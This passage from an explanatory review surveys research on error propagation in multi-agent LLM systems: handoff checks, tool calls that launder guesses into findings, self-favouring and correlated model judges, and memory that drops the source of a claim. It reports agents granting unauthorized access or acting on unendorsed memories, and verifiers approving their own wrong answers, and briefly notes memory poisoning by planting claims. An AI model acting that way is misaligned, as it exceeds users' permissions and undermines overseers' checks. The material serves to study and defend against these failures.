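The same thing could happen to the pump's rating. If one agent writes that the limit is 8 bar, anyone with the data sheet can find in a minute that it is 6. Suppose a second agent writes that the pump runs at 5.5 bar and so has 2.5 bar to spare. A checker now needs two figures and a subtraction to find that the true margin is half a bar. If a third agent writes only that the line has a comfortable safety margin, the checker has no number to look up and must first work out what the claim depends on. Yet that claim may affect the plant more than the original figure did, because a manager can act on it directly, for example by canceling an inspection. Correcting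 the rating in the first document would not change her decision unless someone traced the conclusion back to it. The reviewer who approved the report had no source documents and could check only whether it was consistent with itself.

Singh and Pawar also tested when to check for errors. They ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a program to compare its figures with reference values. Without checks, 60.7 percent of the planted errors survived to the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4 percent, while checks at every handoff left 16.2 percent. The check at the first handoff flagged 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three handoff checks together flagged only 76.9 percent.

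Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their comparison varied more than the timing. The checks between agents corrected errors before the next agent saw them, whereas the end check could only flag them, so it could not reduce the number that survived. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction. All the checks also had access to the correct figures, which a working system would need to get from the filings.

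They also estimate that 89.3 percent of errors escape the check that comes before the reviewer, because it flagged only 10.7 percent of the original 346. But only about a quarter of those errors were still in the text when the check ran, so it may have caught around 40 percent of the ones that remained.

Early checks still have an advantage, since a checker at the first handoff only has to look up a number. But in 87 of the 266 cases where these checks caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left gaps in the reports. Singh and Pawar recommend the same check before an agent saves anything to persistent memory.

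### When models recover

Models can also avoid building on their earlier errors. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Deleting older turns helped models without thinking, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to verify their previous total had mixed results, because the checks used up the context and sometimes contained new mistakes.

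The Qwen3 result may not hold for every thinking model, since the models Nam and colleagues tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limited thinking budget. The researchers had more success with training. Smaller models trained on conversations containing planted errors did 43 to 60 percent better in bad contexts than models given standard training of the same kind.

Telling a model to re-examine the evidence can also help. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,992 six-turn conversations about images, with a false premise in the third turn. Accuracy collapsed in the third to fifth turns, then recovered substantially in the sixth, when the prompt included an instruction to look closely at the image again. The models had access to the image throughout, but the conversation had influenced their answers more. Users who don't suspect an error are unlikely to give that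 instruction.

Models may need a similar cue to correct their own reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that ordinary language models rarely corrected a step unless it had led to a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check. Models trained to reason at length also went back over steps that looked fine. The pump's rating is therefore a difficult case for an ordinary model, because nothing else in the conversation contradicts the figure of 8 bar.

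Dividing a model's reasoning into separate steps makes errors easier to find. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model finds the faulty step and restarts from the last correct one. The method improved results even without outside help, but the largest gains, of 20 to 40 percent, relied on a perfect checker.

A model can reach the right answer without correcting an error in its earlier reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests with errors planted in models' reasoning on math problems. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7 percent of cases on one set of problems and 81.9 percent on another. On the first set, models from the R1 family did so in less than 6 percent of cases, but in 55 to 78 percent they gave the right final answer and left the error in the reasoning. In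 those cases, an agent that copies the reasoning into a report would pass on a wrong figure that an operator reading only the final answer would not see.

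## Does a second model's approval or a tool call add support to a claim?

People often try to fix errors like these by having a second model review the work or by giving the agent a tool to consult. Suppose the assistant at the waterworks calls a tool named "pump expert" before it answers, and the tool returns "8 bar is correct for this pump". This gives the operator much better reason to believe the figure if the tool found the pump in the manufacturer's data sheets, but it may add very little if the tool passed the question to another language model that had no data sheet either. The log would show a successful tool call in both cases.

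### How a guess comes back as a finding

Romanchuk and Bondar think she has gained nothing in the second case. They count a tool call as an epistemic transition, rather than just a causal one, only if it brings in a new observation or a validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

Four conditions define semantic laundering:

1. A claim has weak warrant.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, an interface or another model.
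3. The claim that comes out has strong warrant.
4. No step in between added an observation or a validated rule.

Taken literally, these conditions conflict, because the claim can't gain warrant if nothing has happened to add warrant. The third condition makes sense if it refers to the standing the system gives the claim, which is how Romanchuk and Bondar describe laundering elsewhere.

The main example is an agent with a tool called "risk expert". The agent's model reads a task and requests the tool. The software then runs the tool, which sends the task to a second language model and asks it to assess the risk. The second model answers, for example, "High risk". The software adds this answer to the agent's context as a tool result, just as it would add the result of a database query. The first model then recommends an action based on that answer, although neither model has observed anything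 about the task. An auditor who asked why the system made its decision would learn that the expert tool had recommended it, but couldn't trace the reasons any further.

To prevent this, Romanchuk and Bondar want the software to record which of three classes each tool belongs to.

| Class | What the tool returns | Example at the waterworks | Can the result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
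| **Observer** | The state of something outside the system | A pressure sensor | Yes |
| **Computation** | A fixed transformation of existing observations | A program that averages the sensor's readings | Yes |
| **Generator** | A new statement | A language model asked about the pump | No |

In their sample code, a generator's output is "always weak, regardless of channel", while an observer's output is strong once its status is "confirmed".

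A tool's class doesn't establish where the content it returns came from. Romanchuk and Bondar list database queries as observers, but a query to the waterworks' own notes would return the assistant's saved guess. A web search may also return a page that a language model wrote. The sample code doesn't specify how anyone confirms an observation.

These definitions rest on a more general claim, the Warrant Erosion Principle, which holds that a step that interprets or generates text does not automatically preserve the warrant of its inputs. Suppose a data sheet rates a pump at 6 bar for water below 40 degrees, and a model summarizes this as "6 bar". The figure came from a good source, but the summary omits the condition under which it holds. Romanchuk and Bondar sensibly claim only that a designer can't assume the warrant has survived unless something in the system preserves it, not that every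 summary destroys knowledge. *The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) uses the related term "confidence laundering" for turning uncertainty into unwarranted certainty.

### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar's central result is the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". It rests on three assumptions about the agent's software:

1. The agent's outputs and the tools' outputs are propositions of the same type, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
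2. The software accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. The software gives each proposition a status, which determines whether the system may assert it outright, assert it with conditions or must refuse to. Propositions generated by a model may influence that status.

In the proof sketch, one model generates a proposition $p_1$, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns $p_2$. This second proposition counts as an observation under the second assumption and can influence the status of $p_1$ under the third. One generated proposition has then helped determine the status of another, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular justification. They conclude that a stronger second model can't remove the problem, and that using one language model to judge another is structurally unsound unless the system separates the types.

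This result is conceptual, and Romanchuk and Bondar call it "architectural, not empirical". Their code is a minimal model of an agent, written to illustrate the assumptions. They name several frameworks that they believe satisfy these assumptions, but they don't measure how often working systems satisfy them or how often laundered claims are false.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but only because the proof uses "circular" more broadly than usual. An argument is normally circular if a claim supports itself, whereas here $p_2$ comes from a different model, which could have rejected $p_1$. In the proof, the two models count as "the same epistemic process" because both generate text. By that standard, two witnesses who each describe a car crash would also be justifying their claims circularly, since both produce statements. Their agreement is good evidence if each saw the crash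 and poor evidence if one is repeating the other. The theorem doesn't distinguish these cases. It shows that the support for $p_1$ comes from generated text, but a further premise is needed to show that such text can't support anything.

### How much an approval is worth

Romanchuk and Bondar's rule that generated content is always weak supplies that premise, but it ignores reliability, which a reliabilist would count in a reviewer's favor. Suppose that 60 percent of the assistant's claims about pumps are true. A second model reviews them and approves 90 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Of every 100 claims, it approves 54 true and 12 false, so Bayes' rule gives

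$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{0.66} \approx 0.82$$

The approval raised the probability from 60 to 82 percent, although the second model read no data sheet and took no measurement. If it approved 85 percent of the false claims instead, the probability would rise only to 0.54 / 0.88, or about 61 percent.

| Share of true claims approved | Share of false claims approved | Probability that the claim is true after approval | After rejection |
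|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 90% | 85% | 61% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

All three reviewers approve the same share of true claims, so their approvals differ in value only because they approve different shares of false ones. An approval's value depends on the ratio of the share of true claims approved to the share of false claims approved, which is 3 for the first reviewer and just under 1.06 for the second. The same calculation applies to observers. A pressure sensor stuck at 8 bar would match the assistant's guess whatever the real pressure was, so its reading would add no support.

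The figures of 90 and 30 percent must come from testing the reviewer on claims already known to be true or false, and the results of those tests are observations. If they count among the observations behind an approved claim, the approval adds warrant in something close to Romanchuk and Bondar's sense. They accept sensor readings even though sensors also make random errors, which weakens the objection they would raise that a validated rule can't rely on random generation.

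Their rule is still a good default. The software that receives an approval usually has no figures for the reviewer, so it can't distinguish an approval by the first reviewer in the table from one by the third. A developer who hasn't measured the difference shouldn't assume it is large.

### Reviewers that approve too much

Some reviewers that have been tested resemble the one in the second row of the table. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about images from five medical datasets. Each model answered the questions, then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

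The models also accepted most of the right answers, but their acceptance adds only a little support because they accepted wrong answers nearly as often. The published averages imply that on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, the models accepted about 87 percent of right answers and 73 percent of wrong ones. If an answer again starts with a 60 percent chance of being right, acceptance would raise that chance to 64 percent. On the other four datasets, it would rise to between 61 and 66 percent.

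A system that acts on this kind of approval can become less accurate. In another test, the models could revise their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts as feedback, and average accuracy fell from 41.20 to 38.58 percent. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval.

### Do models favor their own answers?

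A model that reviews its own work may rate it too highly because the work is its own, or because the model can't tell good answers from bad ones on that subject. Researchers have tried to separate these two explanations by studying model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers to math, general knowledge and programming tasks with those of seven other models. The tasks had checkable answers, and the models weren't told which model had written each answer. The models that solved more problems were also better judges, and when they preferred their own answers, they were mostly correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose its own 86 percent of the time in math and 73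 percent in general knowledge.

When a model judge prefers its own wrong answer, it is probably repeating its original mistake and would choose that answer whoever had written it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The rate at which the judge preferred the replacement served as a baseline, since that preference could not come from favoring its own work. Over 37,448 comparisons that repeated earlier experiments, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the earlier findings lost their statistical significance.

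Qwen2.5-72B was one of the models that kept a clear preference for its own answers. In math, it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1 percent of being the better answer, 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This result is based on only 20 questions because the model got so few wrong.

Jin and colleagues used a similar control and found a stronger effect. Each of their six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the verifier had written that answer itself. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the size of the effect may well depend on both.

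If the reviewer's 30 percent approval rate for false claims came from tests on other models' claims, odds ratios of that size would mean that it approves between 50 and 79 percent of its own false claims. Its approval would then raise the probability that one of its claims is true from 60 percent to between 63 and 73 percent, instead of to 82 percent. A developer who wants a model to check its own work therefore has to measure the model's error rates when reviewing that work.

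Checking an answer with a model from a different family helps, according to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which covers 37 models and nine datasets. Models gained little from verifying their own answers or those of closely related models, because they accepted too many wrong answers.

### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

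| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since people also find some wrong answers more tempting than others. Comparisons between models are more informative. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes are ones that another accurate model would also make.

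The overlap also distorts grading. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

Some developers use a panel of judges and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the errors of $k$ judges into a number of effective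 votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, barely more than its best member at 71.8 percent. Nine judges with the same error rates who voted independently would have been right on about 94 percent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators had disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But differences in the level of disagreement explained only 7 percent of the shortfall.

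Other tasks give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges of product labels were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, and a question set with many surprising outcomes would push any group's errors in the same direction.

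A second approval adds less support when the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a claim has a 60 percent chance of being true, and each reviewer approves 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, approval by both raises the probability to 93 percent. But suppose that, of the claims the first reviewer approved, the second approves 95 percent of the true ones and 80 percent of the false ones. The first approval then raises the probability to 82 percent, and the second raises it only to 84. Two records copied from a single source would be redundant for the same reason.

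*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states as a theorem that adding critics from the same family cannot remove errors that the whole family misses. For example, if 40 of every 100 claims are false, and 10 of those 40 are undetectable to every critic in the family, at least 10 false claims per 100 will survive, however many of those critics check them. Reducing that number takes something the family lacks, such as new evidence, a different tool, human expertise or a formal proof.

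### When agreement is still good evidence

Agreement between models gives a claim some support. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them, compared with 72.0 percent for the panel overall. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong, as these were on the other 9.1 percent, but a unanimous verdict was still more reliable than a divided one.

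In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from different families picked the best of 12 candidate answers to each question. Choosing by the panel's agreement found the right answer more often than using a single model as verifier. The result held on all seven benchmarks when the researchers repeated the test with candidates from a different model. The method worked best on competition math, where many wrong answers are possible and two models seldom give the same one. It worked less well on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers, so models are more likely to agree on one.

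How much agreement supports an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three standard benchmarks, between 13.4 and 22.3 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79.0 percent were wrong. A developer who had measured the value of agreement on ordinary questions would greatly overestimate it on hard ones.

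When the task is to find errors instead of approving a single claim, it also matters how many errors the reviewers find between them, which is different from whether they agree. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

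The two reviewers in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors, including 35 that both found. Independent reviewers would have shared about 24. The evidence is weak because Song could not verify some of the session records and used an unaudited program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

### Checks that bring in new evidence

New evidence is much more likely to change a model's answer than an instruction to be more critical. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. When the researchers instead retrieved documents containing evidence against each answer, the models abandoned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's emphasis on observations, although the models still kept most of their wrong answers.

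The evidence need not come from outside the material that the model already has. Jin and colleagues first tried hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again, but in 79.0 percent of the cases where the answer was wrong, the model repeated the same error or a compatible one. They then designed a procedure called MirageCheck, which rechecks each accepted answer in three steps:

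1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the two differ, it names a visible feature that would decide between them.
2. In a fresh context, the model looks for that feature in the image without seeing either answer.
3. The model matches this observation to one of the two answers, and the original approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

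The table compares MirageCheck with plain verification on two of the datasets. The last column again starts from a probability of 60 percent.

| Dataset and method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Probability after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PMC-VQA, plain** | 87% | 73% | 64% |
| **PMC-VQA, MirageCheck** | 67% | 36% | 73% |
| **MedXpert-QA, plain** | 80% | 76% | 61% |
| **MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck** | 46% | 42% | 62% |

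On PMC-VQA, acceptance became considerably stronger evidence that an answer was right, though the procedure also rejected more right answers. Three other datasets showed similar improvements. On MedXpert-QA, the procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by almost half, but it cut the acceptance of right answers nearly as much, so approval was hardly better evidence than before. A low rate of false approvals is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer is reliable, because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will also have a low rate.

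MirageCheck uses the same model throughout, so under Romanchuk and Bondar's classification every step counts as a generator's work and the output should be weak. The results on four of the datasets suggest otherwise. A similar check at the waterworks would give the second model a photograph of the pump's plate and ask it to read the number after "max", without mentioning 8 bar. The model could still misread the plate, but it would no longer be judging whether the assistant's guess sounded right.

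## What happens when memory keeps a claim but loses its source?

Such a check helps a later agent only if the saved note mentions it. If the assistant saves only "The pump's limit is 6 bar", that agent can't tell whether the figure was read off the plate or guessed. The assistant could have included the source in the note, but memory systems usually store short statements.

### How consolidation removes the source

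Consolidation is the step in which an agent turns a record of past interaction into short reusable items. Zhan and colleagues describe the record as a list of passages, each with the role that produced it: the system (meaning the developer's instructions), the user, the assistant or a tool. A language model reads the list and writes a set of memories:

$$C\big((x_1,r_1),\dots,(x_n,r_n)\big)=\{m_1,\dots,m_k\}$$

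The model receives each passage $x_i$ with its role $r_i$, but the memories it writes are plain text. The roles are kept only if the model includes them in that text or the software stores them separately.

Suppose a tool returns a document where a third party says the user lives in Seattle. The model may save "The user lives in Seattle", which is also what it would save if the user had said so. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that designers tune memory systems for brevity and successful retrieval. Hedges, attributions and dates take up space and don't answer likely questions, so the systems tend to drop them.

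Ordinary program code can lose sources too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product whose consolidation code rebuilt each merged item from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a count of the support behind each lesson. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, Mem0 loses sources when it updates a memory, Memobase deletes them, and Supermemory keeps the original passage.

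### Permitted and implied uses

Zhan and colleagues define the resulting error by comparing two sets of uses. A false upgrade occurs when

$$\widehat{\Pi}(m)\nsubseteq\Pi(\ell^{\star}(p,H))$$

Here $p$ is a claim in the history $H$, and $\ell^{\star}$ is the label that correctly describes what the claim's source permits. $\Pi$ gives the uses that label permits, and $\widehat{\Pi}(m)$ gives the uses that the stored memory $m$ implies. The upgrade is false if the memory implies any use that the label does not permit.

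In the Seattle example, the third party's report might permit an agent to mention the report or ask the user about it, but it doesn't permit the agent to change the address in the user's profile. The memory "The user lives in Seattle" implies that the agent may make that change too. Authority collapse is the loss of the source distinctions that would have prevented this extra permission. An attacker could exploit it by planting a claim where an agent will consolidate it into memory, but it also happens when everyone involved is honest.

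### The benchmark

Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench to measure how often this happens. They took 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms, and added claims to each in seven ways, which gave 350 pairs. The two versions in each pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, and differ only in where the claim comes from.

In one pair, the user asks about a cancellation policy. In the first version, the tool's answer also includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the user states this directly. Asterhaven is an invented name, so the model can't know the user's home city from its training. The later task requires the home city, and the agent may use the remembered city only if the user supplied it.

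The researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories. They adapted five from widely used memory products and wrote two themselves, including a minimal one that asked only for durable, useful information. They ran each set with seven models. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether each claim without permission had disappeared, kept its limits or gained permission it should not have had.

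At least one upgrade occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the average rate was 17.8 percent. The table shows how the rate varied with the source.

| Source of the claim | What the memory should not present it as | Claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party report | A fact about the user | 39.1% |
| External procedure | A standing rule | 34.2% |
| Unendorsed claim | An operational fact | 16.6% |
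| Mixed user and tool evidence | An unqualified fact or rule | 16.0% |
| Assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 13.0% |
| External suggestion | The user's preference | 3.3% |
| Tool observation | The user's intention or decision | 2.4% |

Models rarely turned an option listed by a tool into something the user had chosen, perhaps because that requires changing more than the opening words of the sentence. But a third-party report becomes a user fact as soon as the model deletes the mention of the report. An external procedure can become a standing rule just as easily, and may then affect unrelated tasks.

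### Low rates that come from forgetting

The average of 17.8 percent looks modest mainly because the models stored only 26.0 percent of the claims that lacked permission. More than two thirds of those stored claims lost their limits. Mem0's classic instructions with GPT-5.5 was the only combination without upgrades, and it stored none of the 350 claims.

The study's counts make it possible to separate forgetting from care.

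| Instructions | Claims without permission that were stored | Stored claims that were upgraded | Upgraded, as a share of all such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 classic | 8.0% | 94.9% | 7.6% |
| LangMem | 33.9% | 47.3% | 16.0% |
| Mem0-inspired | 17.1% | 95.7% | 16.4% |
| Mem0 additive | 34.2% | 50.1% | 17.1% |
| Minimal | 25.3% | 85.3% | 21.6% |
| Letta | 30.2% | 72.7% | 22.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.2% | 72.1% | 24.0% |

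Mem0 classic is the safest by the last column, but it skipped most claims from tools because its instructions limit memories to user and assistant messages. It also stripped the limits from nearly all the claims it kept. LangMem instructs the model to add a caveat to reported or uncertain information, and Mem0 additive instructs it to attribute information correctly. In these two systems, about half of the stored claims kept their limits.

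Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in the underlying models. Differences between models account for about 63 percent of the variation in the overall upgrade rate, and differences between instructions account for 21 percent. But for the share of claims stored with their limits intact, instructions account for 66 percent of the variation and models for only 20 percent. A developer who can't change the model can therefore still do a lot by changing what it is told to write.

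Forgetting a claim is a poor substitute for keeping its source, partly because the models also failed to store 38.5 percent of the claims users had stated directly. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that two memory systems, Mem0 and MemU, stored fewer and less informative items as conversations grew longer, and that whether they kept a fact depended partly on what surrounded it. A system may therefore forget a third party's report on one occasion and keep it on another.

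To keep the models from forgetting claims, Zhan and colleagues marked each claim in the text and told the models to store it. Compared with the minimal instructions, this raised the share of claims stored from 25.3 to 83.5 percent and the share upgraded from 21.6 to 55.8 percent. The 55.8 percent figure comes from a stress test, since nobody marks claims this way in normal use, but it better shows what the models do with a claim once they store it.

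They then added instructions to preserve who said something, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The models still stored 82.5 percent of the claims, but upgraded only 9.9 percent. Before the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written "The user's home city is Asterhaven" both with and without the marking. It now wrote that a third-party report gave Asterhaven as the home city, and its upgrade rate fell from 56.3 to 0.6 percent. GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell much less, from 54.6 to 29.7 percent.

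### What agents did with the memories

An upgraded memory matters only if an agent acts on it. In a second test, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a ready-made memory and a later request that left out a value needed to carry it out. The agent could call a tool using the remembered value, ask a question or refuse. A program checked whether the agent had called the right tool with exactly the right values. The agent was required to make that call if the user had stated the claim, and prohibited from making it if the claim came from a source without permission.

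| What the agent received | Took the prohibited action | Took the required action |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim without its source, always labeled as unendorsed | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Claim without its source, correctly labeled | 5.8% | 53.9% |
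| Claim with its source and correctly labeled | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The rates in the second row are almost equal because the agent saw the same sentence in both cases. A general warning that memory may be unreliable halved both rates, so agents acted less often but no more selectively. Correct labels cut the prohibited actions to about a ninth and slightly increased the required ones.

Putting the source in the wording did surprisingly little. It helped most with external suggestions, where the rate of the prohibited action fell from 48.3 to 19.4 percent. For third-party reports, the rate fell only from 52.3 to 45.4 percent.

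The comparison with labels is not entirely fair, though, because the prompts with labels also explained what each label allowed, including that unendorsed content could not supply a protected value without the user's confirmation. Agents given "A third-party report says" received no such rule and may have treated a report as sufficient. To measure how much the labels themselves contribute, researchers would need to give both groups the same rule.

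### Recovering the label automatically

In practice nobody hands the agent a correct label, so the system has to produce one. In the full pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. Qwen3.7-Max then reread the original conversation and picked the message that most directly established each memory. A program converted the role behind that message into one of three labels:

- **Authorized**, for anything the user stated or endorsed;
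- **Attested**, for the assistant's own assertions;
- **Unendorsed**, for content that came through a tool.

The software stored the label with the memory, and Gemini later acted on both. This order matters because the source can be recovered only while the conversation still exists. Other designs also try to keep the distinction from the start. The memory in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), for example, separates what the user provided from what the agent derived or found elsewhere.

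Without labels, the agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9 percent). With predicted labels, it took none and completed 140 of the 350 permitted tasks, compared with 139 without them. On the 70 pairs not used to choose the models, prohibited actions fell from ten to zero and completed tasks stayed at 20.

The true error rate may be above zero even though no errors were observed. The 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, and the researchers' 95 percent interval extends to 7.1 percent. The predicted labels were also too permissive for 26 of the 4,453 memories, although none of these mistakes led to a prohibited action in this run.

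Labels also can't restore claims that were never saved, which partly explains the completion rate of 40 percent. The memory writer had stored only 256 of the 350 claims that users stated directly. Even when the claim was stored, the agent completed little more than half of the tasks.

### Permission, evidence and truth

The results for writing depend on a model's judgment of whether a stored sentence had kept its limits. Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max check 8,686 of these judgments, with hard cases deliberately overrepresented, and it agreed with the first model on 84.6 percent. A third model settled the disagreements, and using the majority verdicts changed the overall upgrade rate only from 17.8 to 18.0 percent. This is reassuring, but all three judges were language models and may share some errors. The action results don't have this weakness because a program scored them.

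The benchmark's policy also ranks the assistant's own statements above everything that comes through a tool, which would make no sense as a ranking of evidence. This ranking probably had little effect on the action tests, because neither Attested nor Unendorsed content could supply a protected value without the user's approval. A designer can also give trusted tools their own label.

The benchmark doesn't establish whether the user lives in Asterhaven. A third-party report may be true, and an agent that acts on it may do what the user would have wanted. The 50.3 percent figure is therefore the rate of acting without permission, whether or not the information was true. A user can also be wrong about her own pump, and a correctly labeled memory would then let the agent act on her mistake.

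### A fact that was once true

An agent that loses the circumstances of a claim can also act on something false. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, ran the Mem0 and LangMem products on constructed conversations about access to a computer system. Early in each conversation, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, but she later lost this status and could only view files.

Mem0 and LangMem both updated their memory when the conversation that mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator also included the later change to her role. An agent that controlled access then wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened in a session that wasn't passed to either product, both kept the statement that Alice had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0's memory and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. The statement had been true when someone made it,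 but the stored text included no sign that it might be out of date.

Kwon also varied the wording of the false claim and showed it directly to five models. The flat statement that Alice was an administrator led to unauthorized access on 81 percent of requests. Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference to only one model, and falsely attributing it to the "system of record" made no clear difference to any. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0 and 40 percent. Adding "reportedly" had a much smaller effect, and no effect on four of the models.

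This fits the modest effect of source wording in AuthMem-Bench. Preserving "reportedly" in memory may not solve the problem, because agents tend to ignore the word. In one test, Kwon told the memory writer to keep the speaker's uncertainty, which reduced wrongful access from 45 to 10 percent without making the agent hesitate over claims that had been confident from the start.

Kwon's warnings seem to have worked less well than Zhan and colleagues' labels. A note that the memory was unverified helped the two Anthropic models considerably but barely affected the other three. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful access, but agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. The results probably differ because Zhan and colleagues gave different labels to permitted and unpermitted claims and explained what each allowed, while Kwon's instruction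 applied to right and wrong memories alike.

Agents did much better when they could consult a directory of current access rights. The three models tested made no wrongful grants and no unnecessary referrals, because they now had evidence of Alice's current status. Kwon ensured the directory was correct, so the result would not apply to one that is out of date. The scenarios were all written by hand, so they can't show how often systems in real use fail this way.

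A source that survives the first summary may still disappear in the next one. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and degree of certainty either in a bracketed remark or in labeled fields. Two models then compressed them into very short notes. With one model, the qualification survived in 30.3 percent of cases with fields and 14.4 percent with brackets. With the other, it survived in 56.1 and 40.8 percent. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Fields clearly work better under this much compression, but they don't guarantee that the qualification survives if a language model is free to rewrite them.

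### Lost sources in factual answers

An agent can lose track of sources even when it only has to answer a question. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. Past conversations mention her first screenplay, a later project and a recent work. If some of these mentions refer to the same screenplay at different stages, an agent that treats each mention as a separate fact will count too many.

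They call this provenance-role collapse. The agent no longer distinguishes what someone said from what a model inferred, or a fact from a phrase that merely helps to find it. Their system, MemIR, stores these separately:

- **evidence**, which consists of exact passages from the conversation;
- **cues**, such as names and dates, which help with the search;
- **claims**, which are the only items that count as facts.

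Every cue and claim $x$ must point to at least one passage in the set of stored passages $S$:

$$\emptyset \neq \mathrm{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

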